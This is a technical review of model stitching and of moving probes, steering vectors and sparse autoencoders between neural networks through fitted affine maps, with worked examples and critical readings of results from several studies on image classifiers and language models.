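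The table shows Smith and colleagues' results for this and two other joins. In one, an ImageNet network feeds a network that classifies bird songs from images of their sound frequencies, and the joined network is tested on classifying ten kinds of ImageNet photo. In the other, the source network was trained on photos with altered textures, which pushed it to rely on shape.

| Source | Target | Joined accuracy, earliest to latest join | Intact target on its own task |
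|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | 5%, 4%, 97%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet network | Birdsong network | 15%, 19%, 25%, 46%, 76%, 88% | 78% |
| Altered-texture network | ImageNet network | 11%, 11%, 18%, 30%, 45%, 49% | 76% |

The birdsong result is weaker evidence than it looks because the joined network beats the intact target only at the last join, just before the final classifier, where performance depends on the source alone. The noise result is stronger because accuracy is already 97% at the third join, with several nonlinear layers still to come.

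Smith and colleagues think these joins work mainly because the source's hidden states form a separate cluster for each class. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. They also cut a digit network in two and trained a connector to shift every answer by one, so that the joined network labelled a 0 as a 1. This also worked, especially at later layers.

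A failed join is also hard to interpret. The altered-texture network classified only 56% of images correctly on its own task, so its hidden states may not have separated the classes well enough. The connectors were trained for only 20 passes through the data, with no tuning, so training may have failed to find a good connector even though one exists.

Direct matching would prevent some of these false matches. It can't be used with pure noise, because there is no input to give the target. With plain colour patches, it would train the connector to copy the digit network's response to the patches, and that network can't sort them by colour. But if every 0 in the fitting images is on a red background and every 1 on a green one, a map from a colour network could still predict much of the digit network's hidden state. The fitting inputs should therefore include combinations that break such links,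 such as a 0 on green.

### Matching the layers after the join as well

Direct matching treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not the target's later layers use the part that is wrong. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, therefore also compare the joined network with the intact target at the layers after the join. Their connector minimizes the average of

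Σ_l c_l · ‖ĝ_l(x) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖,

where g_l(x) is the intact target's hidden state at layer l and ĝ_l(x) is the joined network's. The sum runs from layer j to the last layer before the classifier. The weights c_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the length of g_l(x) keeps layers with large hidden states from dominating. With only the first term, this is a scaled version of direct matching. The method needs no labels and doesn't use the target's final answers.

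Athanasiadis and colleagues tested how easily each objective leads the connector to rely on misleading cues. While fitting the connector, they added a small marker to every image, using a different one for each class. Neither network had been trained with these markers. Connectors trained on the task depended on the markers and did worse on clean images. Connectors fitted by direct matching or the new method still worked on clean images, but they also used the markers in some joins between networks with different tasks.

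In some cross-task tests, the new method also held up best when the connector was trained on images from only a few classes. When both networks had the same task, the method had a clear advantage only if the connector was trained on a single class.

The researchers also found that direct matching does better when fitted on the full training set than on the 100 images Balogh and Jelasity used. In networks with batch normalization, updating the running averages for the joined network also helped. A poor direct match may therefore be due to poor fitting, so both adjustments are worth trying before rejecting a pair of layers.

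The triangle remained under the new method. Deep source layers could still feed early target layers much better than the reverse, and this pattern grew stronger as the objective included more of the later layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects how the networks process information and is not just a side effect of training on the task. This at least partly conflicts with Balogh and Jelasity's explanation.

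The two findings may be easier to reconcile if we distinguish between a layer having usable information and corresponding to the target layer. A deep layer may contain enough information to produce the target's later hidden states, even if it has lost details that the early target layer normally holds, so the join can work although the layers aren't counterparts. Averaging the scores for both directions helps because a shallow layer usually can't replace a deep one. In Athanasiadis and colleagues' tests within one network, this average correctly matched each layer with itself.

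A revised version of the paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), addresses the problem of different cues more directly. For each image, the researchers start from random noise and generate another image that gives the source nearly the same hidden state. They then fit the connector to the target's responses to these generated images. If the target relies on details that the source ignores, it will respond differently to images that the source doesn't distinguish, and no connector can reproduce the difference. With this change, direct matching and functional latent alignment largely stopped using the misleading markers.

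### Which objective to use

Task-loss matching is most useful for ruling out a pair of layers. If a connector with this much freedom can't make the joined network work, even when it starts from direct matching and trains long enough, the source layer probably lacks something the task requires. Success is much weaker evidence that the layers match, because noise can also pass this test.

Direct matching scored by distance is better than task-loss matching for choosing between candidate layers. Raw distances aren't comparable between target layers whose hidden states differ in size, so it's better to use R² on new inputs and to fit maps in both directions. Direct matching also takes much less compute. For networks with 32 and 42 layers, a full comparison takes 1,344 regressions in each direction, while task-loss matching would need as many training runs.

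Direct matching is also the natural choice for moving a probe or an SAE, because both were trained on hidden states like those the target normally produces. A connector trained on task loss could give perfect answers while producing very different hidden states. A steering vector also depends on whether the later layers can use the mapped hidden states. Running the joined network after direct matching tests this, and if the later layers can't use them, functional latent alignment is worth trying.

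The correctness probe comes from layer 20 of a 32-layer model. To use it on an 80-layer model, we need a map from the larger model into the smaller one, so the larger model is the source. The candidates were layers 20, 50 and 68. If language models show the same triangle as image networks, task-loss matching might reject layer 20 but would probably accept both layer 50 and layer 68, since both are at least as deep, relative to their network, as layer 20 of the smaller model. Direct matching in both directions is more likely to distinguish layer 50 from layer 68, though nearly all the evidence for it so far comes from small image classifiers.

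## Fitting a map between two layers and moving findings through it

A layer map pairs up layers but doesn't translate between their hidden states. That takes an activation map, usually an affine one (a matrix plus a constant) fitted by direct matching. Call the model that already has a probe, steering vector or SAE model A, and the new model B. The forward map goes from A to B and the reverse map from B to A:

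h_B ≈ F·h_A + f

h_A ≈ G·h_B + g

The reverse map needs its own fit, because F has no inverse if the models differ in width. Even at equal widths, the best reverse map is generally not the inverse of the best forward map.

Fitting either map takes four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and save the hidden states at the two chosen layers, paired by token.
2. Set aside some whole texts for testing. Setting aside single tokens isn't enough, since tokens from the same text have similar hidden states.
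3. Fit the matrix and the constant on the remaining texts.
4. Compute R² on the held-out texts, and again on texts like those behind the finding.

Least squares picks the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimizes

Σ ‖h_B − F·h_A − f‖² + α·‖F‖².

Let X and Y hold the hidden states of A and B, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The exact solution is then

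Fᵀ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

f = (average h_B) − F·(average h_A),

and α = 0 gives ordinary least squares. The matrices XᵀX and XᵀY can be added up batch by batch, so there is no need to store millions of hidden states.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on the last tokens of 12,800 texts, made from 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that is only about three texts per weight in each row of the matrix. Plain least squares would fit a lot of noise with so little data, so they used ridge regression and chose α on 3,200 other texts. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) used ten million tokens.

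The ridge penalty harms findings that depend on low-variance directions. Suppose two coordinates in B are twice their counterparts in A. We fit the map with α = 1 on four inputs, whose hidden states in A are (−1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). The weight for the first coordinate is 8/(4 + 1), or 1.6 instead of 2. For the second, it is 0.08/(0.04 + 1), or about 0.08. The map has almost erased the second coordinate, but this barely lowers R² because that coordinate varies so little.

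A good value of α for one pair of models may be useless for another. In the models Sadeghi and Becker used, hidden states had a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

Bello and colleagues note that several maps may be valid, particularly when the source is narrower than the target. A least-squares fit, though, has only one solution if the fitting texts vary along every direction of the source. If they never vary along some direction, the map can treat that direction in any way without changing the error, so a steering vector along it could end up anywhere in B. This is another reason to include texts like those behind the finding.

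### What a narrow model can't reach

The forward map's outputs all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than A's hidden states have. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a map from the smaller model to the larger one misses at least 1,280 dimensions, no matter how much data is used to fit it.

The limit matters more when B's hidden states vary more along the missing directions. A subspace of 2,304 dimensions can keep at most the variance in B's first 2,304 principal components. If those components contain 95% of the variance but the map's R² is only 0.6, most of the error has another cause.

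*VERS* fits ridge maps that take hidden states from larger Qwen3 models to the 1.7-billion-parameter model and back. With all states scaled to the same length, the round trip kept 58% of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The 8B model's hidden states are twice as wide as the 1.7B model's, so the narrower width could explain part of its loss. But the 30B model has the same width as the 1.7B model, 2,048 numbers, so width can't explain why it lost 31% of its variance. The 1.7B model may lack some of the larger model's information, or hold it in a form that a linear map can't recover.

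### The rules for steering vectors, probes and SAEs

A steering vector v displaces the hidden state in A, which changes the mapped state in B by

(F·(h_A + v) + f) − (F·h_A + f) = F·v.

The constant cancels, so the vector for B is F·v. Its strength needs tuning again because hidden states in B may be much longer or shorter.

Bello and colleagues keep the constant and use F·v + f. This adds f to every vector they move, so v and −v no longer map to opposite vectors. The error is small if f is short compared with F·v, but there is no reason to include f.

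A probe computes a score w·h_A. In B we have only h_B, but the reverse map gives an estimate of h_A:

w·h_A ≈ w·(G·h_B + g) = (Gᵀ·w)·h_B + w·g.

The probe for B therefore has the weights Gᵀ·w, which is why the correctness probe needs a map from the larger model to the smaller one. Leaving out the constant w·g changes which inputs pass the threshold, but not how the probe ranks them.

Using A's SAE on B requires both maps. We map B's hidden state into A, run the SAE and map the result back. The SAE's encoder computes E·h + e and then sets most scores to zero, and its decoder computes D·s + d, where s holds the remaining scores. Since both maps are affine, we can merge them into the encoder and decoder to get a new SAE for B.

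| Part | In model A | In model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | v | F·v |
| Probe weights | w | Gᵀ·w |
| Constant added to the probe's score | c | c + w·g |
| SAE encoder weights | E | E·G |
| SAE encoder constant | e | e + E·g |
| SAE dictionary directions | D | F·D |
| SAE decoder constant | d | F·d + f |

Each row of the encoder is transferred the same way as a probe, and each dictionary direction the same way as a steering vector. The decoder constant is a position rather than a displacement, so f itself is applied to it.

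### An example with two and three dimensions

Suppose each hidden state in A has two numbers, t for tense and l for language. B has three numbers: t, t + l, and one for formality, which A doesn't represent. If formality is unrelated to tense and language, and every number averages zero, the best maps are

F = [1 0; 1 1; 0 0] and G = [1 0 0; −1 1 0],

with semicolons between rows. The last row of F is zero because A's hidden state contains nothing that predicts formality.

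| Direction in A | Steering rule, F·v | Probe rule, Gᵀ·w |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Language, (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The language probe (−1, 1, 0) gives (t + l) − t = l, as it should. If we had moved the probe by the steering rule instead, its score would be t + l, which depends on tense as much as on language. Steering B with (0, 1, 0) raises l by 1 and leaves t alone. Steering with the probe's vector would lower t by 1 and raise l by 2.

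The two rules agree if F is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose B instead holds t, 0.6·l and 0.8·l. Then F = [1 0; 0 0.6; 0 0.8], and its transpose reverses it exactly, so we can set G = Fᵀ. The probe rule then gives Gᵀ·w = F·w, the same as the steering rule. Both rules map the language direction to (0, 0.6, 0.8). Stretching all of B equally would change the vectors' lengths but not their directions.

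Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect of using the wrong rule. They moved truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for all six source-target pairs, which gives 12 cases. For probes, the table shows the moved probe's above-chance score as a fraction of that of the target's own probe. For steering vectors, it shows the moved vector's effect relative to that of the target's own vector.

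| What they moved | Cases | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes into Gemma | 4 | 86–91% | −10% to 17% |
| Probes into Llama or Qwen | 8 | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Steering vectors from Gemma | 4 | 62–81% | −13% to 7% |
| Steering vectors from Llama or Qwen | 8 | 44–93% | 21–85% |

The right rule did better in every case. The difference was largest with Gemma, probably because its hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the maps far from orthogonal. Between Llama and Qwen, the wrong rule often works well enough for the mistake to go unnoticed.

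Fitting an orthogonal map removes the choice between rules. Sadeghi and Becker did this with a version of Procrustes for layers of unequal width. Probes moved this way did about as well as those moved with the ridge map in 10 of the 12 cases. The two sentiment probes moved into Gemma kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% with the ridge map. Sadeghi and Becker didn't use the orthogonal map for steering, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steers with an orthogonal map between models and uses ridge regression as a benchmark.

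### Joining small and large models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved all three kinds of finding between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They picked a layer of the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's layer | Chosen by SVCCA | Proportional |
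|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 6 layers | Pythia 160M, 12 layers | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | Gemma-2-9B, 42 layers | 20 | 33 | 32 |

Two of the chosen layers are two places earlier than proportional pairing predicts, and the third is one place later. SVCCA may have missed better layers, since it found the right one at most half the time in Leask and colleagues' tests on GPT-2. Chen and colleagues didn't try other layers, so some of the losses in their experiments could come from the pairing.

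They trained the forward and reverse maps together. With F(h) and G(h) now including the constants, the loss is the average of

‖F(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖G(h_B) − h_A‖² + λ·‖G(F(h_A)) − h_A‖² + λ·‖F(G(h_B)) − h_B‖²,

with each squared length divided by the number of coordinates. The first two terms are direct matching in both directions. The last two are an invertibility penalty, which is low when a trip to the other model and back returns the original hidden state. After comparing several values, they set λ = 1. Training took two passes over 180,000 web documents, without special tokens such as the marker that begins a text.

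Fitting the two maps separately shrinks displacements, and the penalty counteracts this. Suppose each model's hidden state is a single number with variance 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. Least squares gives a slope of 0.8 in each direction, so a displacement of 1 comes back from a round trip as 0.64. With λ = 1, both slopes rise to about 0.96 and the displacement comes back as 0.92. The prediction error in each direction increases only from 0.36 to 0.39. A moved SAE makes the same round trip, so it should lose less with the penalty.

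Chen and colleagues then measured how well the joined models predict the next token. In the table, "small to large" joins the smaller model's early layers to the larger model's late ones. "Large, small, large" means the larger model's hidden state passes through both maps and returns to the larger model. Lower losses are better, and each percentage is relative to the intact version of the model that finishes the computation.

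| | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small to large | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Large to small | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| Small, large, small | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.53 (under +1%) |
| Large, small, large | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

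The damage is greater than the percentages suggest. Because the loss is a logarithm, a rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the joined Gemma model gives the correct next token, on average, only about 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model gives it. For GPT-2, the figure is 73%. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the joined models' losses as close to those of the intact models.

They also say that the smaller model limits how well the joined model performs. This fits GPT-2, where the small-to-large join does almost exactly as well as the smaller model alone, but not the other two pairs, where the join does clearly worse than either model. In those pairs, the map must lose some information or pass it to the late layers in a form they can't use.

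The round trips help separate the width limit from other problems. For Gemma, passing the 9B model's hidden state through the 2B model's narrower space raises the loss by 0.30, while starting from the 2B model's own hidden states raises it by 0.92. The second rise is about three times the first for Gemma, six times for Pythia and eight times for GPT-2. So the narrower space can hold most of what the larger model's late layers need, but the smaller model's own hidden states don't provide it.

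The near-perfect reconstruction after mapping from the smaller space to the larger one and back is weak evidence that the models match. The larger space has more dimensions, so even a random forward map would usually allow perfect reconstruction.

### Moving sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from each smaller model to its larger partner without further training. They measured what share of the variance the SAE's output left unexplained, and how much next-token loss rose when this output replaced the hidden state.

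| | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, original SAE in smaller model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Unexplained variance, moved SAE in larger model | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Rise in loss, original SAE | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss, moved SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In the Gemma pair, moving the SAE raised the unexplained variance from 0.21 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the increase to the width limit, since a moved SAE can detect and write features only in a subspace as wide as the smaller model.

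The width limit can't explain much of the GPT-2 result, though. The two maps alone raise the loss by 0.04 and the original SAE raises it by 0.08, but the moved SAE raises it by 0.96. The maps can probably carry details of the larger model through directions that the smaller model hardly uses. An SAE trained on the smaller model doesn't learn to keep those details, so they disappear when it rebuilds the hidden state. For Gemma, the increases from the maps and the original SAE add up to 0.80, close to the moved SAE's 0.85.

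A moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia 160M from random weights and from the moved SAE. At around 90% explained variance, the moved start needed 30–50% less compute, even counting the compute used to fit the maps, which was about 1% of that for a full SAE training run. The entries' directions also changed less during training than they did from a random start, so many were already near their final values.

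Moving the SAE saves compute only if the smaller model's SAE already exists or is wanted anyway. Training that SAE took about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 12 × 10¹⁶ for one on the larger model. Halving the second figure saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, fewer than the smaller model's SAE took to train. This estimate leaves out the operations needed to compute the hidden states.

For small dictionaries, fitting the maps could take more compute than it saved. In curves fitted to the results for both Pythia and GPT-2, the error fell more slowly with added compute when training began from the moved SAE than from a random start, so the advantage may shrink in longer runs. The new SAE also inherits any dictionary entries that never become active.

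Bello and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that two models' features are linearly related, but their fit may be no better than chance. They fitted a matrix from the dictionary directions of a Gemma-2-9B SAE to those of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, with 16,384 entries each. The error had a norm of 114, which they consider low. If every direction has length 1, as is common in SAEs, the whole dictionary's norm is √16,384, or 128, so the fit accounts for 1 − (114/128)², or 21%, of the squared length. A fit with 3,584 inputs per entry would account for about 22% even if the dictionaries were unrelated.

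The poor fit isn't evidence against a linear relation either, because the calculation pairs dictionary entries by position, and separately trained SAEs list their features in unrelated orders. A moved SAE keeps its entries in the same order, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Moving probes

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the Pythia pair. They trained an ordinary probe on the 70M model's hidden states, then applied it without retraining to mapped hidden states from the 160M model. On average, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the 160M model.

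They also tested probes that use only 1 to 50 SAE entries, chosen for having the largest difference in average activation between the two classes in the smaller model. With the moved SAE, the unchanged probes beat probes on random entries in most tasks, but they did poorly on tasks about programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same entries brought their accuracy close to that of probes based on an SAE trained on the larger model. Results on GPT-2 were similar.

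The recovery suggests that the right entries had transferred but their activations had changed in size or relative importance. A few labelled examples from the new model may therefore be enough to repair a probe that does badly at first. Such examples are also needed to tell whether the probe needs repair.

### Moving steering vectors

To test steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other languages. They used parallel texts from the European Parliament and took the average hidden state in the other language minus the average in English. After scaling this vector to length 1, they steered with

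h′ = h + (z − h·v)·v,

which sets the component of h along v to z, its average on text in the desired language. They moved v with the forward map and measured z again in the new model, so the method still needs some text from the new model in that language. The table shows how often 163 prompts got an answer in the right language. Without steering, this almost never happened.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, moved from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, moved from 9B |
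|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% | 76% | 63% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

German moved almost perfectly in both directions and Czech hardly at all. Greek moved much better to the smaller model than to the larger one.

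The averages overstate how well the moved vectors worked in the 9B model. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the moved vectors beat the model's own by 44 to 60 percentage points. The model can evidently answer in these languages, so its own vectors must have been poor. For the other 16 languages, the model's own vectors averaged 37% and the moved ones 13%.

Chen and colleagues also divide the moved vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector, and cap the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and 1. They interpret this as evidence that steering transfers well for some languages and poorly for others. The raw percentages support this, but the ratio isn't a reliable measure. Polish gets a ratio of 1 on the 9B model, although each vector worked for about 1% of prompts. Latvian gets 0, but the model's own vector never worked, so the score doesn't show that moving the vector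 made steering worse.

Languages that were more common in the web text used for fitting tended to move better. This may be because the map is fitted on few examples of the directions that separate a rare language from English. An easy test would be to add text in the desired language to the fitting set.

Chen and colleagues had less success moving vectors for following format instructions between the chat versions of the two models. They suspect that the map handled chat prompts badly because its training text contained none of the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Some of the vectors were also noisy before the move because they came from only about ten pairs of examples.

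### Which features move well

To see which SAE features transfer, Chen and colleagues separated structural features from semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite a sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." A feature that responds to the last comma in a list is active for both sentences, so it counts as structural, while a feature for food is active only for the first and counts as semantic.

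For each feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied its activation on a token by its direct effect on the model's score for the actual next token. They then correlated these products between the smaller model and the larger model, which used the moved SAE. Structural features mostly had high correlations. Semantic features split into a group that moved well and a group that moved badly. They suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

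The fitting method could produce the same pattern, as Chen and colleagues point out. Structural features tend to be active more often, so they account for more of the variance, and fitting them well does the most to reduce a map's squared error. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would show how much of the difference remains. The categories are also noisy. The rewritten sentences all keep words such as "but", so a feature for that one word counts as structural.

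They also checked a few features with known functions in GPT-2. Two features that affect how confident the model is in its next token kept their characteristic properties after the move. A third makes an attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, focus on the first token of the text, which effectively turns the head off. After the move to GPT-2 medium, this feature still did this to one head but had the opposite effect on another. A moved feature can therefore keep its old function and gain a new one, and testing only for the old function would miss the new one.

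## Transfer to much larger models and across model families

Chen and colleagues connected models from the same family, the larger less than five times the size of the smaller. Other studies have used a single linear map between one pair of layers to connect a model to one over a hundred times larger, or to one from a different developer.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Ihor Vitenko transferred a steering vector that makes reasoning models recheck their work less. These models write out long solutions before answering, and many paragraphs begin with "Wait" or "But" and recheck earlier steps. Vitenko took the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B just before 35 such paragraphs in a single solution, and used a natural language autoencoder to turn each one into a text description. He edited each description to predict that the solution would continue, then converted the original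 and edited descriptions back into hidden states. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of hidden states, and he added it only at paragraph breaks.

The vector came from layer 20 of 28, counting from 0. For each larger Qwen3 model, he chose the layer at the same relative depth, about 70%, and fitted a ridge map on about 46,700 tokens from web pages and both models' reasoning. He also tuned the steering strength for each model. The table shows the results on 400 mathematics questions and the change in accuracy on harder competition problems.

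| Model | Layer | Tokens saved, moved vector | Tokens saved, vector made in the model | Accuracy change, in points | Accuracy change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 30% (not moved) | – | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 32% | 27% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 34 of 48 | 30% | 26% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 67 of 94 | 35% | not tested | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction shortened solutions at every model size. The reductions are similar partly because Vitenko chose, among the strengths that kept accuracy acceptable, the one whose reduction on separate questions was closest to the 1.7B model's. Random vectors sent through the same maps made solutions 3.5% to 7.2% longer, which is a better sign that the direction itself transferred. The small accuracy losses on the 400 questions are less reassuring because the larger models already solved 98–99% of them.

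The explainer's vector, once moved, worked better than the vector made in each larger model, but the two are also different kinds of vector. Each larger model's own vector is the average hidden state before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs. When Vitenko made this kind of vector in the 1.7B model and moved it to the 8B model, it saved 22%, compared with 27% for the 8B model's own. Moving this vector therefore reduced its effect by about a fifth, so the explainer's vector seems to work better because it was already better before the move.

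Vitenko tried other layers only in the 8B model. Layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, and layer 18 was too weak. Proportional pairing gives layer 26 and end alignment gives layer 28, so these results don't show which rule is better. The rules differ much more for the 235B model, where proportional pairing gives layer 67 and end alignment gives layer 86, but he didn't test other layers there.

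### Moving the explainer itself

The explainer has two networks built from the 1.7B model, one that describes a hidden state in text and one that rebuilds it from the description. To use the explainer on a larger model, Vitenko mapped the larger model's hidden state into the 1.7B model's space, ran the explainer, and mapped the result back. Like an SAE, the explainer has to reconstruct the whole hidden state, so transferring it is a harder test than transferring one direction. The table shows the share of variance recovered on web and chat text, with all hidden states scaled to the same length. On the 1.7B model's own hidden states, the explainer recovers 0.63 of the variance.

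| Starting point and steps | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's state, through both maps and the explainer | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1.7B model's state on the same text, through the explainer and one map | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Larger model's state, through both maps only | 0.58 | 0.69 |

In the first two rows, giving the explainer the larger model's hidden state instead of the 1.7B model's own improved the reconstruction by less than 0.02. So most of what the explainer recovered was information the 1.7B model already had from reading the same text.

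A second test used places where the two models differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explainer works on the larger model, its descriptions of the two models should differ in the same direction. They did, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19. Measuring how far each state lay along the steering vector, without generating any text, gave correlations of 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. A single direction thus kept more of what was specific to the larger model than the full explainer did.

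### Probes and steering vectors across three families

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well the two uses of a direction transfer between the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They chose a relative depth of about 44% in advance, which gives layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, counting from 0.

With the ridge maps from encyclopedia text and the correct rules, transferred probes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance score of the target model's own probes, and transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of its own vectors. The percentage was higher for probes than for steering vectors in 11 of 12 cases. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, the ranges were 89–96% for probes and 30–79% for steering vectors.

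Part of the gap arises because probe scores have a ceiling. Suppose the target's own probe separates the average scores of true and false answers by 2.66 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this gives a probe score of 0.97. A moved probe with only two thirds of that separation still scores about 0.90, which is 84% of the original's margin above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations instead, probes kept 65–79% of the separation for truthfulness and sentiment and beat steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases.

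Probes therefore seem to transfer better, but the evidence is limited. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The cases also share the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects several results. Finally, the maps fitted the concept texts less well than encyclopedia text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from real differences between models.

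They didn't try other layer pairs, but they did test each model's own directions at ten depths. Matching the target's own vector can be a low standard. Qwen's own sentiment vector had an effect of 0.59 at layer 14 and 1.36 at layer 28. The vector moved from Llama had 93% of the layer 14 effect, but only about 40% of the layer 28 effect. The comparison is rough, because steering at the two layers also disturbed the model's other predictions by different amounts.

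A moved vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors moved from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

### The Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis

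Bello and colleagues propose a general reason why linear maps should work. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for some layer in each there is an affine map such that

h_target ≈ A·h_source + p

for all inputs similar to the training data. Each model, they suggest, represents part of a larger set of features common to all such models. Let u be a vector that describes an input in this shared space. The two hidden states are then

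h_source = P_S·u + b_S and h_target = P_T·u + b_T,

where P_S and P_T reduce u to each model's width. They derive A = P_T·P_S⁺, where P_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

The derivation gives an exact map only if the source keeps everything the target represents. The hypothesis allows some error but sets no limit on it. It also requires only one good pair of layers, so a failure at any particular pair doesn't refute it.

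To test the idea, they moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. They first used SAE features for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. A map from the smaller model's feature activations to the larger model's hidden states produced stronger steering than a map between the two models' hidden states. In this test, they did not compare the transferred vectors with vectors made in the larger model.

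In a second test, the researchers steered the 9B model with its own vector and with the moved one on 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as openness. They measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other with each vector, then correlated the two sets of results across questions. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

High correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model's preferred answers vary between questions even without steering. If it strongly favors one answer on some questions and the other answer on others, two vectors with almost no effect would also give highly correlated results. Comparing how much each vector changes each answer would remove this problem, and testing a random vector would show how much correlation to expect by chance.

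Bello and colleagues write that they chose layers at similar relative depth, but all their listed maps join layer 20 of the 2B model's 26 layers to layer 20 of the 9B model's 42, which are 77% and 48% of the way through. Chen and colleagues joined layer 20 of the same 2B model to layer 33 of the same 9B model, and they also moved some vectors successfully. The studies used different behaviours and measures, so they don't show which pair is better. But since both pairs worked, a successful transfer doesn't show that the chosen target layer is the only one that would work.

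### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They call the choice of layers a hyperparameter, a setting to choose by hand, and their main results don't compare different layers. For each of 11 concepts, they fitted a least-squares map on the same texts that define the steering vector. They then repeated the test with maps fitted on texts about a different concept.

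The table shows the results for happiness. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10. Where a cell has two scores, they are for the two source models, following the order Llama2, Qwen2, Llama3.1.

| Model steered | No steering | Own vector | Moved, map from happiness texts | Moved, map from unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2, 8.9 | 6.3, 5.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.3, 7.7 | 3.9, 7.4 |
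| Llama3.1-8B | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.3, 7.7 | 6.7, 7.7 |

Vectors moved with maps from the happiness texts raised the rating by 3.4 points on average, slightly more than the models' own vectors did (3.1). Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts can share one map, but for happiness, the average gain fell to 1.3 points and varied widely when the maps came from unrelated texts.

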